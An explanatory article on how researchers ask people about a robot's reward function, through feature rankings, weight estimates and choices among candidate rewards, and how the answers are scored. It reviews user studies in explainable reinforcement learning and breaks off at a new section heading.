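# Asking people directly what a robot's reward function values: feature rankings, weight estimates and choices among candidate rewards

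## What does it mean to ask someone what a robot cares about?

A robot that plans its own behaviour needs a way to tell better outcomes from worse ones. In much of robotics, this is a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does and that the robot tries to maximise. Engineers write some reward functions by hand, and robots learn others from ordinary users. For example, the owner of a household robot might show it how to set the table, and the robot would search for a reward function that scores the owner's way highest. Saying that such a robot "cares about" spills means that spills change its score.

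People who teach the robot, work next to it or certify it as safe form beliefs about that rule, and these beliefs can be wrong. Researchers use the term "mental model" for a person's beliefs about how the robot decides. The term is common in human-robot interaction and in explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make the decisions of reward-trained software understandable. Nobody can observe a mental model, so researchers ask questions and score the answers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) scored the mental models of 124 people to compare two explanations of a software agent in a simple strategy game. One explanation showed where the agent's attention fell, and the other showed the rewards it expected. Only people who got both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group.

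The most literal way to find out what someone believes about a robot's reward function, or scoring rule, is to ask them about it. Such a question is called a direct probe. Engineers can usually read the actual rule from the robot's software, so the person's answer can be compared with it.

### A delivery robot on a muddy grid

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a robot that carries a package across a grid of squares, some of them muddy. Mud counts against the robot three times as heavily as a step, so we can say it loses 1 point for each step and 3 for each mud patch. The robot also earns points for recharging its battery, but if we leave that out, the reward function has two features, steps taken and mud crossed. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task that the reward function may count. Each feature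 has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature changes the reward and in which direction.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual way of writing this down:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here s is the situation the robot is in, φ(s) lists the values of the features in that situation, and w lists the weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, so the reward function is linear. For the delivery robot, w = (−1, −3), where −1 is the weight on steps and −3 is the weight on mud. The reward for a whole route is the sum of the rewards the robot collects along it.

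Suppose the straight route to the destination takes 4 steps and crosses one mud patch, so it scores −4 − 3 = −7. Going round the mud takes 6 steps and scores −6, so the robot goes round. Now add a second patch next to the first, so that the straight route still crosses only one patch but the way round takes 8 steps. The detour now scores −8 and the straight route still scores −7, so the robot drives through the mud. Lee and colleagues use a pair of scenes like this to show how someone's mental model of a robot can be wrong. Someone who has watched only the first delivery learns that mud is bad but not how bad, and may reasonably expect the robot to take the long detour the second time.

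Only the ratio between the weights affects what the robot does. Doubling both, to −2 and −6, doubles every route's score but doesn't change the order of the routes. Lee and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the length of the weight vector at one. Anyone who asks people to guess weights has to account for it too.

### Where the weights come from

A user who wants mud to count three times as much as a step rarely enters that weight directly. Instead, the user gives the robot examples to learn from. In a demonstration, the person shows the robot a whole route. In a correction, the person changes the robot's course while it is moving, often by pushing it. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes the robot presents. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits all of these into one framework by treating each as a choice that a person makes because it scores well on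 the reward function they have in mind. The options are explicit in a comparison, while in a demonstration they are implicit and consist of every route the person could have shown.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, spell out what the robot gets from such a choice. They assume that people usually, though not always, pick the option with the higher reward. In the limiting case where people never slip, every piece of feedback reduces to one or more inequalities of the form

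w · (Φ(preferred route) − Φ(other route)) ≥ 0

where Φ adds up the features along a route. Take a user who demonstrates the 6-step detour when a 4-step route through one patch was available. The difference in features is 2 extra steps and 1 less mud patch, so 2 × (step weight) − (mud weight) ≥ 0. If a step costs 1, mud must cost at least 2. Suppose the user then compares the two routes in the second scene and prefers the muddy one to the detour with four extra steps. By the same arithmetic, mud costs at most 4.

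The robot has learned that the penalty for crossing a mud patch equals between 2 and 4 steps. On a grid, a detour between two fixed points always adds an even number of steps, so more choices between one patch and a detour cannot distinguish a penalty of 2.5 from one of 3.5. A choice between two patches and six extra steps would. Larian and colleagues prove a more general result: even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. They also find that the most useful kind of feedback depends on the amount available. Demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most when there were only five pieces of feedback, because a single demonstration shows that one route is better than many alternatives, while comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited.

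A teacher therefore has a reason to know the robot's current weights. Sanneman and Shah argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people who can see the gaps in what a robot has learned can teach it more efficiently. A user who wrongly believes that the delivery robot already has the right weight for mud will stop teaching too early, and one who wrongly believes that it has learned nothing about mud will repeat old lessons.

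Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measured the second kind of waste. Their example is a household robot that learns from several family members how to set the table. One teaches it about utensils on Monday, another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday, and then the first needlessly teaches it about the mug. In simulation, teaching by someone who knew exactly what the robot had learned took about half as many rounds as letting the robot choose its own questions. Part of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons.

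They then ran a study in which 101 people took turns with a simulated co-teacher to teach a robot. Depending on the condition, the robot reported whatever would best correct the person's picture of its learning, summarised its own belief, or reported nothing. Its final weights were closest to the true ones with the corrective reports. These reports also helped people teach, since the robot improved more from participants' own lessons than it did with no reports, but they did not beat the plain summary on this measure.

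People do not reliably learn what a robot cares about from ordinary interaction. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that has already learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To settle the height, it shows its owner a low motion and a high one, and the high one happens to leave the dishes unstacked. The owner concludes that the robot is still uncertain about stacking.

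A teacher has two reward functions in mind, the one they want the robot to have and the one they think it has learned so far. A direct probe concerns the second, and its wording has to make that plain, because a teacher who badly wants the robot to stay out of mud could easily answer with their own preferences.

### Three forms of the direct question

The simplest form is a feature-ranking question, which asks people to order the features by how much the robot cares about them. For the delivery robot, the question might be "Rank these by how much they matter to the robot: steps taken, mud crossed", and the correct answer puts mud first.

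Sanneman, Tucker and Shah used this form in 2023 with a different grid, in which each of the 25 squares had its own reward between −1 and +1 and so acted as a feature. Participants were told, "Please rank the squares in the above grid in order of importance", and could give equally important squares the same number. "Importance" meant the size of the weight regardless of its sign, so in the question's worked example, squares worth +1 and −1 share first place and squares worth 0 come last. This definition is sensible, but it means a ranking doesn't show a weight's sign or how large it is. Someone who thinks mud adds 3 points to the delivery robot's reward would rank the two features exactly as someone who knows that mud subtracts 3, or someone who thinks it subtracts 300.

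In a weight-estimate question, people give the weights, or at least their signs. An example is "If the robot loses 1 point for each step, how many points does it gain or lose for each mud patch it crosses?" The right answer is that it loses 3. The question fixes the value of a step because of the scaling problem. Otherwise, a person could answer −6 for mud and −2 for steps, which would describe the robot's behaviour correctly but look wrong. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, asked people for their "best guess as to the weights" after they had watched a robot and predicted its routes. As a first pass, Lee checked only whether each guess had the right sign.

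With a candidate-choice question, people do not have to produce anything. They pick the robot's reward or goal from a list, which for the delivery robot could run as follows:

- Reach the destination in as few steps as possible, mud or no mud.
- Avoid mud, however long the detour.
- Treat a mud patch as being as bad as three extra steps.
- Cross as much mud as possible.

The third option is correct. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call this task goal prediction. The researcher writes several reward functions that do not overlap and trains a separate agent on each. Participants see one agent in some situation, together with an explanation of its behaviour, and choose its goal from descriptions in everyday language. In the paper's example, the agent is a soldier in a small game world, and the candidate goals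 include protecting a villager, killing skeletons and dying as soon as possible. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including goals that look irrational to a human, like the last option on the delivery robot's list. The answers are easy to score, but researchers must also build and train the agents that participants never see.

### Asking for the route instead

A behaviour-prediction test asks people what the robot will do, without asking about its reward function. The researcher shows a person a new grid with the robot, the destination and some mud, and asks them to draw the route the robot will take. In a 2022 test of this kind, Lee and colleagues told participants which features the reward function counted but not the weights, showed them five deliveries, and then asked for the robot's route in six new grids. They also replaced the mud and the other objects with abstract shapes and colours,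 so that participants had to rely on what the robot did instead of what they already thought about mud.

To pass this test using knowledge of the reward function, a person has to get the weights roughly right and then plan with them, comparing routes as the robot would. A direct probe checks only the weights. Lee's 2024 thesis treats the planning as a serious obstacle, since it can be hard to work out the best route even from exact numbers, especially when there are many features. A person can also draw the right route with the wrong weight, as someone who thinks the penalty for mud is 2.5 would in both of the scenes above. Experiments are needed to find out how often people's two kinds of answer agree.

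In next-action prediction, people predict only the agent's next move rather than its whole route. Gyevnar and Towers consider this easy to check and usable in almost any environment, but also open to lucky guesses and not very informative about tasks that run to hundreds of moves. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, object to relying on it because agents are trained to maximise their total reward over a whole episode, and a single move may reveal little about that total. For example, if the delivery robot's first move is a step to the left, it could be starting a detour round the mud or simply heading for its destination.

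Sanneman and Shah had already distinguished these two families in 2021, because studies that explained reward functions to people had no standard way of measuring whether the explanation had worked. They proposed dividing the possible assessments for linear reward functions into those about features and those about behaviour, with two formats each. The table applies these four formats to the delivery robot. A "trajectory" is a complete path through the task.

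| Assessment | Format | What a person might do for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| About features | Free response | Describe in their own words what raises or lowers the robot's score |
| About features | Selecting from a list | Tick the things that affect the score: steps, mud, the colour of the package |
| About behaviour | Choosing between trajectories | Look at two routes on one grid and pick the one with the higher reward |
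| About behaviour | Giving the best demonstration | Draw the route that earns the robot the most |

The 2023 experiments by Sanneman, Tucker and Shah used two questions of different kinds. Participants answered a ranking question, then saw the same reward values again and clicked to mark the best path from a start square to a goal square.

Ranking questions and weight estimates belong on the feature side of this division. Choices among candidate rewards are harder to place. They would belong there too if the candidates were lists of numerical weights, but the descriptions participants read tend to be about how the robot behaves, such as avoiding mud however long the detour. A person could choose among those by matching them to the routes they have watched, without thinking about weights.

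## How are the answers scored?

### Comparing two orders

A ranking question leaves the researcher with two orders of the same features: the participant's order and the one that follows from the robot's weights. Sanneman and colleagues compare them pair by pair. They list every ordering of two features that the participant's ranking implies, such as "mud above steps", do the same for the robot, and calculate

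FR = |H ∩ T| / |H ∪ T|

The feature-ranking score compares the participant's set of pairwise orderings with the true set. It is the number of orderings that the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, and it runs from 0 to 1.

The delivery robot's two features make only one pair, so suppose it also earns 2 points for recharging and loses half a point for every turn. Its weights are now −3 for mud, +2 for recharging, −1 for steps and −0.5 for turns, listed from largest to smallest in absolute value. These four features make six pairs. A participant who answers "mud, steps, recharging, turns" gets five pairs right and reverses recharging and steps. The score is 5/7, or 0.71, rather than 5/6, because the reversed pair adds two orderings to the union, one from each ranking.

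Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of matching pairs and divides by the total. The same answer gets (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. When neither ranking contains ties, tau = (3 × FR − 1)/(1 + FR), so the two scores always rank any two answers in the same order.

Random rankings average 0 on tau but 0.37 on the feature-ranking score when there are four features. Of the 24 possible orders, one reverses no pairs (score 1), three reverse one (0.71), five reverse two (0.50), six reverse three (0.33), five reverse four (0.20), three reverse five (0.09) and one reverses all six (0). A score of 0.71 is therefore a little over halfway between chance and a perfect answer. A 0.71 from a single participant is weak evidence that they weren't guessing, because a random order scores at least that high one time in six.

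The chance level also depends on the number of features. It is 0.50 for two features, 0.40 for three, 0.37 for four and 0.36 for five, and it approaches one third as the list grows. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared simple reward functions with complex ones. If such a comparison uses the feature-ranking score, the score would drop somewhat between two and five features even if everybody guessed.

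Neither score depends on how far apart two weights are. Swapping mud and recharging lowers either score as much as swapping steps and turns. If recharging were worth 1.01 points, ranking steps above it would lower a participant's score as much as before, although the mistake would hardly ever lead to a wrong prediction about the robot.

### Signs and ties

"Importance" here means the size of a weight, so a participant who reads the question differently can know every weight and still score badly. Suppose a participant knows all four weights but ranks them from most rewarded to most penalised: recharging, turns, steps, mud. Only the two pairs that put recharging above steps and above turns match the true order by size, so the score is 2/10 = 0.20, well below the score expected from guessing. Ranking by signed weight is also reasonable, so the researcher has to choose one convention, state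 it and score by it. Sanneman and colleagues showed participants examples of correct answers before the task began, which should have prevented some of this confusion.

Ties need a rule as well, because the formula does not specify what a tie adds to the set of orderings. If "equal" counts as a third answer for a pair, someone who ranks the four features correctly except for a tie between recharging and steps scores 5/7 = 0.71, the same as someone who reverses those two. If a tied pair adds nothing, that person scores 5/6 = 0.83. I find the second rule easier to defend for a person who is unsure, since a tie is a smaller mistake than a reversal.

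How ties are scored matters more when many of the true weights are equal. In the worked example that participants saw, the 25 squares make 300 pairs, and 100 of those are ties. Someone who gave every square the same number would score 0.20 if "equal" counted as an answer and 0 if ties added nothing.

Kendall's tau has a variant for this purpose, tau-b, which *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses to compare people's preferences between robot trajectories with the preferences that a reward function implies:

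tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of matching pairs, Q the number of reversed pairs, X the number tied only in the reward function's order, and Y the number tied only in the person's. The participant with one unnecessary tie scores 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91. The formula leaves out pairs tied in both orders, so correctly judging two features equally important earns no direct credit. A participant who ties every feature gets no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

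Some participants rank two or three features and leave the rest blank. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which also compares preferences between trajectories, handles partial rankings by using only the available comparisons. Applied to features, that rule would give full marks to the answer "mud comes first", since all three orderings it contains are correct. The feature-ranking score for the same answer would be 3/6 = 0.50, because the three missing orderings still count in the union.

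### Written answers and ticked lists

A ranking question gives participants the features, but when people describe the reward function in their own words or tick features on a list, the score also has to cover whether they named the right ones. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* puts features and pairwise orderings into one set and measures the overlap between the person's set and the robot's. A reward function with four features gives a set of ten items, four features and six orderings.

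To score a free response, a researcher first has to code the text. The answer "It avoids mud above all, likes to recharge and doesn't want a long route" names three features and places mud above both recharging and steps, for five correct items and a score of 5/10. But "above all" could also mean that mud outranks turns, which the participant never mentioned, and a coder who reads it that way would award 6/10. The coder also has to decide whether a participant who left out an ordering didn't know it or was just being brief. Free response has no obvious chance level, because there is no fixed set of answers to guess from.

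Selecting from a list removes the coding problem but makes guessing possible, so the list includes decoy features, which the robot's reward does not use. Suppose a participant ticks all four real features, orders them correctly, and then adds the colour of the package in last place. The participant's set now has 15 items (five features and ten pairwise orderings), and the robot's set contains ten of them, so the score falls from 1 to 10/15 = 0.67. Leaving out turns, the least important real feature, instead of adding a decoy would lower the score slightly more, to 6/10. Ticking everything is a poor strategy. With four decoys on the list, a participant who ticked all eight features and ranked the decoys last would score 10/36 = 0.28.

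This way of counting penalises putting colour first and putting it last equally, because the robot's set contains no orderings that involve colour and every such ordering counts as an extra item. Yet a person who thinks that colour outweighs mud has misunderstood the robot far more badly than one who puts colour last. A researcher can fix this by giving each decoy a weight of zero and including it in the robot's own ranking. An otherwise correct ranking of the five features then gets full marks with colour last, but scores 6/14 = 0.43 with colour first, because four of the ten pairs are reversed.

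In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested whether scores of this kind measure the same thing. Participants answered questions scored with four measures. Sanneman used factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, and found two components. One reflected how closely a person's features and weights matched the robot's, and the other how closely the behaviour matched. This supports treating free responses and list selections as measures of one thing, but it does not show which is more accurate for a given participant.

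### Scoring guessed weights

Scoring weight estimates by their mean squared error from the true weights can favor a worse answer. The original delivery robot has weights of −1 for a step and −3 for mud. The answer −2 and −6 differs from these only in scale, but its error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A participant who answers −1 and 0, and so believes that the robot ignores mud, has a lower error of 9/2 = 4.5.

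Rescaling both weight vectors to length one before comparing them fixes this. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses this normalisation. Dividing the delivery robot's weights by their length, √(1 + 9) = 3.16, gives −0.32 and −0.95, and rescaling the answer −2 and −6 gives the same result. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) applies the same idea to reward functions that need not be weighted sums. Before rescaling, it also removes potential shaping, a kind of extra reward that changes the points along the way without changing which behaviour is best.

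Three measures are common or easy to apply. Sign accuracy measures whether each guessed weight has the correct sign. It needs no rescaling, but it treats −0.1 and −300 as equally good answers for mud, and random guessing gets both signs right a quarter of the time. Cosine similarity, which robot-learning researchers often call alignment, multiplies the two weight vectors feature by feature, adds the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Normalised error is the distance between the two vectors after rescaling. If each vector is rescaled to length one, this distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so it contains the same information as the cosine.

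The table scores six guesses at the weights. Its last column shows whether someone who held those weights would choose the right route in the two earlier scenes, one where the detour around a mud patch adds two steps and one where it adds four.

| Guess (step, mud) | Signs right | Cosine similarity | Normalised error | Routes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −6 | both | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 of 2 |
| −1, −2.2 | both | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2 of 2 |
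| −1, −4.5 | both | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 of 2 |
| −1, −6 | both | 0.99 | 0.16 | 1 of 2 |
| −1, −1.5 | both | 0.96 | 0.27 | 1 of 2 |
| −1, +3 | step only | −0.80 | 1.90 | 1 of 2 |

The method of rescaling can change which answer looks better. The true weight for mud is −3, so guesses of −6 and −1.5 are each wrong by a factor of two. If the researcher fixes the weight for a step at −1 and subtracts, −1.5 is the closer guess, with an error of 1.5 compared with 3 for −6. Under cosine similarity, −6 is closer. No rescaling method is neutral, so a study that reports only one of these scores should say how it rescaled the weights.

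The table also shows that guesses of −2.2 and −4.5 have practically the same cosine, but someone who believes −4.5 wrongly expects the robot to take the long detour. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives a similar example of a vehicle whose reward function trades path length against jerky motion. The true weights are both 0.5, and the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine of 0.98. On one route, the path planned with (0.4, 0.6) falls 0.08 points short of the best possible reward, and the path planned with (0.6, 0.4) falls 0.52 short. With a different destination, (0.6, 0.4) produces the best path and (0.4, 0.6) falls 0.17 short.

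They also prove that any cosine below 1, however close, puts no limit on the reward a robot can lose. In simulations of a vehicle, a driving task and an arm serving drinks, they drew weights at random and found average correlations of 0.41 to 0.45 between an estimate's cosine and the reward it earned. Some estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the achievable reward. Conversely, a robot can plan the best trajectory from weights that are not quite right, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out. The guess of −2.2 in the table is an example.

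Weight scores are still useful because a cosine does not depend on which scenes the researcher chose. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that the reward earned in one situation was often a poor guide to the reward earned in another, and two scenes in the table above cannot distinguish a guess of −6 from a guess of +3. The estimates in their study were random numbers, so the size of the correlations may differ for human participants, but the mathematical point applies to any guess.

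### Units and ranges

A feature's weight depends on the units it is measured in, and rescaling the whole vector does not correct for this. If a robot loses 1 point for each metre it travels, measuring distance in centimetres changes the weight to 0.01 points per centimetre. The robot behaves the same, but the weight on distance is 100 times smaller, so distance may drop several places in the correct ranking.

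Real reward functions often mix units. *CRED* (2026), a study of learning from people's choices between trajectories, sets a robot arm's weights to −2 for each waypoint (a point along the arm's path) over electronics, −1 for the length of the path, and −0.1 for each waypoint over fruit or over accessories. Ranked by weight, electronics come first and length second. If the length is in metres, switching to centimetres would change its weight to −0.01 and put it last. If the software recorded waypoints twice as densely, each would need half the weight to produce the same behaviour, and electronics would tie with length. The outdoor navigation task in *CRED* doesn't have this problem, because all five of its features are distances and a change of unit affects them equally.

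Cosine similarity has the same problem. Suppose each square of the delivery robot's grid is a metre wide and the reward function measures distance in centimetres, so the true weights are −0.01 for distance and −3 for mud. A participant who gets the distance weight right but gives mud a weight of −0.1 thinks the robot would go only 10 centimetres out of its way to avoid a mud patch, when it would go 3 metres. The cosine similarity is still 0.995, because the distance weight is too small to have much effect on the vector's direction.

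A feature's importance can be measured by how much difference it can make over a stated range, which is its weight multiplied by the amount it varies. In the scene with the short detour, the two routes differ by two steps, worth 2 points, and one mud patch, worth 3. Mud matters more, so the robot goes round. In the scene with the long detour, they differ by four steps and one patch, so steps matter more, at 4 points to 3, and the robot drives through. The answer to "What matters most to the robot?" therefore changes between the scenes, although the weights stay the same. These products are also the same whether distance is measured in metres or centimetres. In the grid that Sanneman and colleagues used, each feature is a square that the path either includes or leaves out, so all the ranges are equal and the weights can be compared directly.

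Decision analysts have studied the same problem in people's judgements of their own priorities since at least the 1970s. They score an option, such as a car, on each attribute and add up the weighted scores. Analysts often scale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. An attribute's weight then has to shrink when the options differ little on it. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and is choosing among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Without an adjustment, the cheapest car wins because of a $200 difference, although it is no better than the others on anything else. Cutting the weight on price to about 18% makes the most expensive car win.

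People tend not to make this adjustment by themselves. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes and found that people changed their weights by less than the theory requires. Monat reports their results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. According to Monat, an earlier study by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, found that the range had a negligible effect on the weights.

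The wording of the question makes a large difference. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking. According to Monat's summary, the index was 0.12 when people were asked directly for importance, 0.62 when they weighed the swing from the worst to the best outcome on each attribute, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they traded one attribute off against another. Fischer argues that people take ranges into account when the task makes them compare differences in value across attributes.

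These participants were reporting their own values, and people may answer differently when reporting a robot's reward function. Still, "Rank these features by importance" is the wording that did worst, and people may well answer it from a general sense that mud is bad. Monat prefers to keep importance weights and stretch the scale to cover the whole range that the person considers realistic. For a robot, the researcher can print the ranges in the question: "Which changes the robot's score more, going from 4 steps to 8, or from no mud to one patch?" A trade-off version would be "How many extra steps lower the robot's score as much as one mud patch?" The answer, 3, needs no rescaling, and the question states its unit. But this version is very close to asking how far the robot would go to avoid the mud, so it is hard to tell whether the participant is reporting a weight or predicting a route.

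## How well do people rank features and estimate weights?

Researchers have seldom asked people to rank every feature of a reward function or estimate its weights numerically. They usually ask narrower questions, such as whether a weight is positive or negative, or which of two features matters more to the agent. People tend to beat chance on these questions, but in four such studies even the best-performing groups earned only about 55% to 65% of the available marks.

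### Is the weight positive or negative?

In the 2024 thesis, Lee came closest to asking a true weight-estimate question. Each of the 204 participants learned about two robots on small grids. One was the delivery robot, which had the same weights for steps and mud as before and gained 3.5 points for recharging. The other also lost 1 point for each step, but it gained 0.825 for each step on a skateboard and 0.4875 for each step along a marked path. As in the 2022 route-prediction test, Lee told participants the features but not their weights and drew the objects as abstract shapes. Participants learned how a robot behaved, predicted its route in six new grids, and then guessed its weights.

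One group watched a fixed series of demonstrations. A second group also took tests between lessons and saw the right answer after a mistake. Participants in the third group, which had the fullest teaching, also saw an extra demonstration after a mistake and then took more tests until they got one right. Every group had a median of 11 demonstrations and tests for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot. The table shows how many participants gave weights with the correct signs.

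| Teaching | Delivery robot | Skateboard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 34 of 66 (52%) | 36 of 66 (55%) |
| Tests with feedback added | 37 of 68 (54%) | 34 of 66 (52%) |
| Extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 40 of 68 (59%) | 37 of 68 (54%) |
| All participants | 111 of 202 (55%) | 107 of 200 (54%) |

Lee marked each participant once per robot, so "correct" presumably means that all three signs were right. Someone who guessed every sign at random would be correct one time in eight, or one time in four if they assumed that steps lose points and guessed the other two signs. The participants did much better than either. The marking is also strict, since a person who gets each sign right 82% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all three right only 55% of the time. Even so, Lee was surprised by how many people got even the signs wrong.

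The differences between the groups are too small to mean much. For the delivery robot, the best and worst groups differ by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, and for the skateboard robot there is no trend. Lee called the measure exploratory. Two answers for the delivery robot and four for the skateboard robot were lost to technical problems.

The fuller teaching did improve people's predictions. Lee scored the predicted routes by regret, which is how much less reward a route earns than the best possible one. Average regret fell from 0.42 after demonstrations alone to 0.24 after the fullest teaching, and most of the drop came from the skateboard robot. One needless trip through mud adds 0.64 to the delivery robot's regret.

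Lee suspects that people do not work backwards from routes to weights as methodically as the teaching method assumes. With the harder skateboard robot, they may have copied patterns of movement instead. Some participants may also have given the skateboard's weight the wrong sign because they correctly noticed that the robot loses points while riding. Each step on the skateboard earns 0.825 points but also carries the usual 1-point penalty, for a net loss of 0.175. A participant who noticed this loss could write down a small negative weight, even though the true weight is positive.

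### Which of two features matters more?

The simplest ranking compares two features. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked for such comparisons in two games. In one, an agent drives a car on a highway and earns points for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-most lane. In the other, Pacman eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A few larger "power pills" briefly turn the ghosts blue, letting Pacman eat them for extra points. The researchers trained several agents for each game, each with a different reward function.

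The survey asked which of two things "the Pacman cares about more", such as eating normal pills or eating power pills, and offered a third answer, "cares about both the same", so random clicking would be right a third of the time. The third option was necessary because some agents valued both things equally. One car, for example, earned points only for driving in the right-most lane and nothing for speed or lane changes.

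After exclusions, 127 people answered about the cars and 159 about Pacman. Everyone saw scenes of each agent at work, which the researchers sampled at random for some participants. For others, they picked moments when the choice of action greatly affected the agent's expected reward. Some people also saw a bar chart of how much reward of each kind the agent expected from an action, a method called reward decomposition. The bar charts led to significantly more correct answers in both games. Showing important moments helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bar charts made no significant difference overall.

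*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) later used three of the same car designs and the same form of question: "which component do you think the agent (green car) cares about more", followed by two features. Each of 115 people saw four scenes per car, and the kind of explanation varied between people. Those who saw only the scenes got 31% of the comparisons right. The score was 42% with a video that also showed where the car would have ended up after its second-best action, 45% with reward bars, and 64% with both. In a second study, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation on different cars and scored 40% with the video, 48% with the bars and 63% with both.

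These scores should be compared with chance, which depends on the number of possible answers. If participants could choose only between the two named features, chance would be 50%, and neither the video nor the bars alone would reach it. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, which makes sense only if there was a third option, as in the earlier survey. Chance would then be 33%, and the people who saw only the scenes did no better than guessing.

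In *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), participants saw five scenes from each of three Pacman agents and selected up to two of six objects (Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries) as most important for the agent's strategy. For each agent, they earned a point if they selected the right object and nothing else, though they could also select Pacman without losing the point because every agent depends heavily on knowing where Pacman is.

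Participants could earn one point per agent, for a maximum of 3. Picking one object at random for each agent would average 0.5, and picking two at random would average 0.2. The 30 people who saw only the scenes averaged 0.8. Two other groups also saw altered versions of the scenes in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently. The 28 people who saw scenes altered by an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw scenes altered by the study's own method averaged 1.65, or 55% of the maximum.

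Some of that improvement may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They recruited 30 people per group and excluded anyone who never looked at the altered scenes, a rule that could only remove people from the two groups that had them. They excluded seven people from the best-scoring group, under this rule or the checks on speed and written answers, and none from the group with plain scenes. Inattentive people may therefore have remained only in the comparison group.

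### What the answer key counts as caring

In these studies, the "right" answer often describes what the agent usually does, which can differ from the priorities in its reward function. One of the Pacman agents in the study by Septon and colleagues earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a blue ghost. Blue ghosts had the highest weight, but the researchers ranked normal pills first in the answer key because the maze contains so many of them that the agent spent its time collecting them. They based the key on watching each agent play several full games and on the rewards it expected.

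This is a sensible reading of "cares about", and it resembles multiplying a weight by the amount the feature varies. But a participant who had read the reward function from the software would have given the wrong answer. The problem also makes it hard to compare results between studies. For an agent that Huber and colleagues trained on the game's own points, the right answer was blue ghosts, even though those points are nearly the same as the ones above multiplied by ten, apart from a penalty for dying.

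Another of their agents earned a point for every step in which no ghost killed it. Its reward function counts only survival, but survival was not on the list, and the correct answer was ghosts. To reach that answer from the reward function, a person has to reason that staying alive means avoiding ghosts. The question therefore tested people's understanding of the agent's strategy, and the scores don't measure how well they would have identified the source of its reward.

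A large difference in weights can also be nearly invisible in behaviour. Septon and colleagues gave their "blue ghost" agent weights that made a ghost worth at least 2,000 times as much as a normal pill, if the weights multiply the points above. Yet the total rewards the agent expected from the two were close. Only 12% of people who saw randomly sampled scenes without bars recognised that it valued ghosts more, which is so far below chance that the scenes must have misled them. The best group reached 31%, still slightly below chance.

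### In people's own words

Anderson and colleagues gave their 124 participants no list of features. In a laboratory session of up to two hours, each person followed an agent through 14 decisions in a war game. For each decision, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points when it damaged enemies and lost points when it or its allies were harmed. At the end, participants had to "describe the steps in the agent's approach or method".

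Two researchers each sorted a fifth of the answers using 18 codes. Their agreement was above 80%, measured with the same overlap formula as the feature-ranking score. One of them then sorted the rest. The marking scheme gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. More subtle observations earned a small bonus, and errors led to a small deduction. Written answers have no chance level, so the only useful comparison is between groups.

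Of the four groups, one saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps of the agent's attention, one saw both and one saw neither. Only 46 of the 124 people wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of those had seen the bars. The bars also helped people notice that the agent expected penalties for hitting its allies even when it was attacking an enemy, a flaw left over from training, when it sometimes attacked at random. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars. The maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to being destroyed. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps.

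People probably knew more than these counts show, because they leave things out of written answers. A ranking question would have drawn out more, but it would have uncovered the unnecessary penalties only if the researchers had already known about the flaw and put it on the list.

### Telling people the weights

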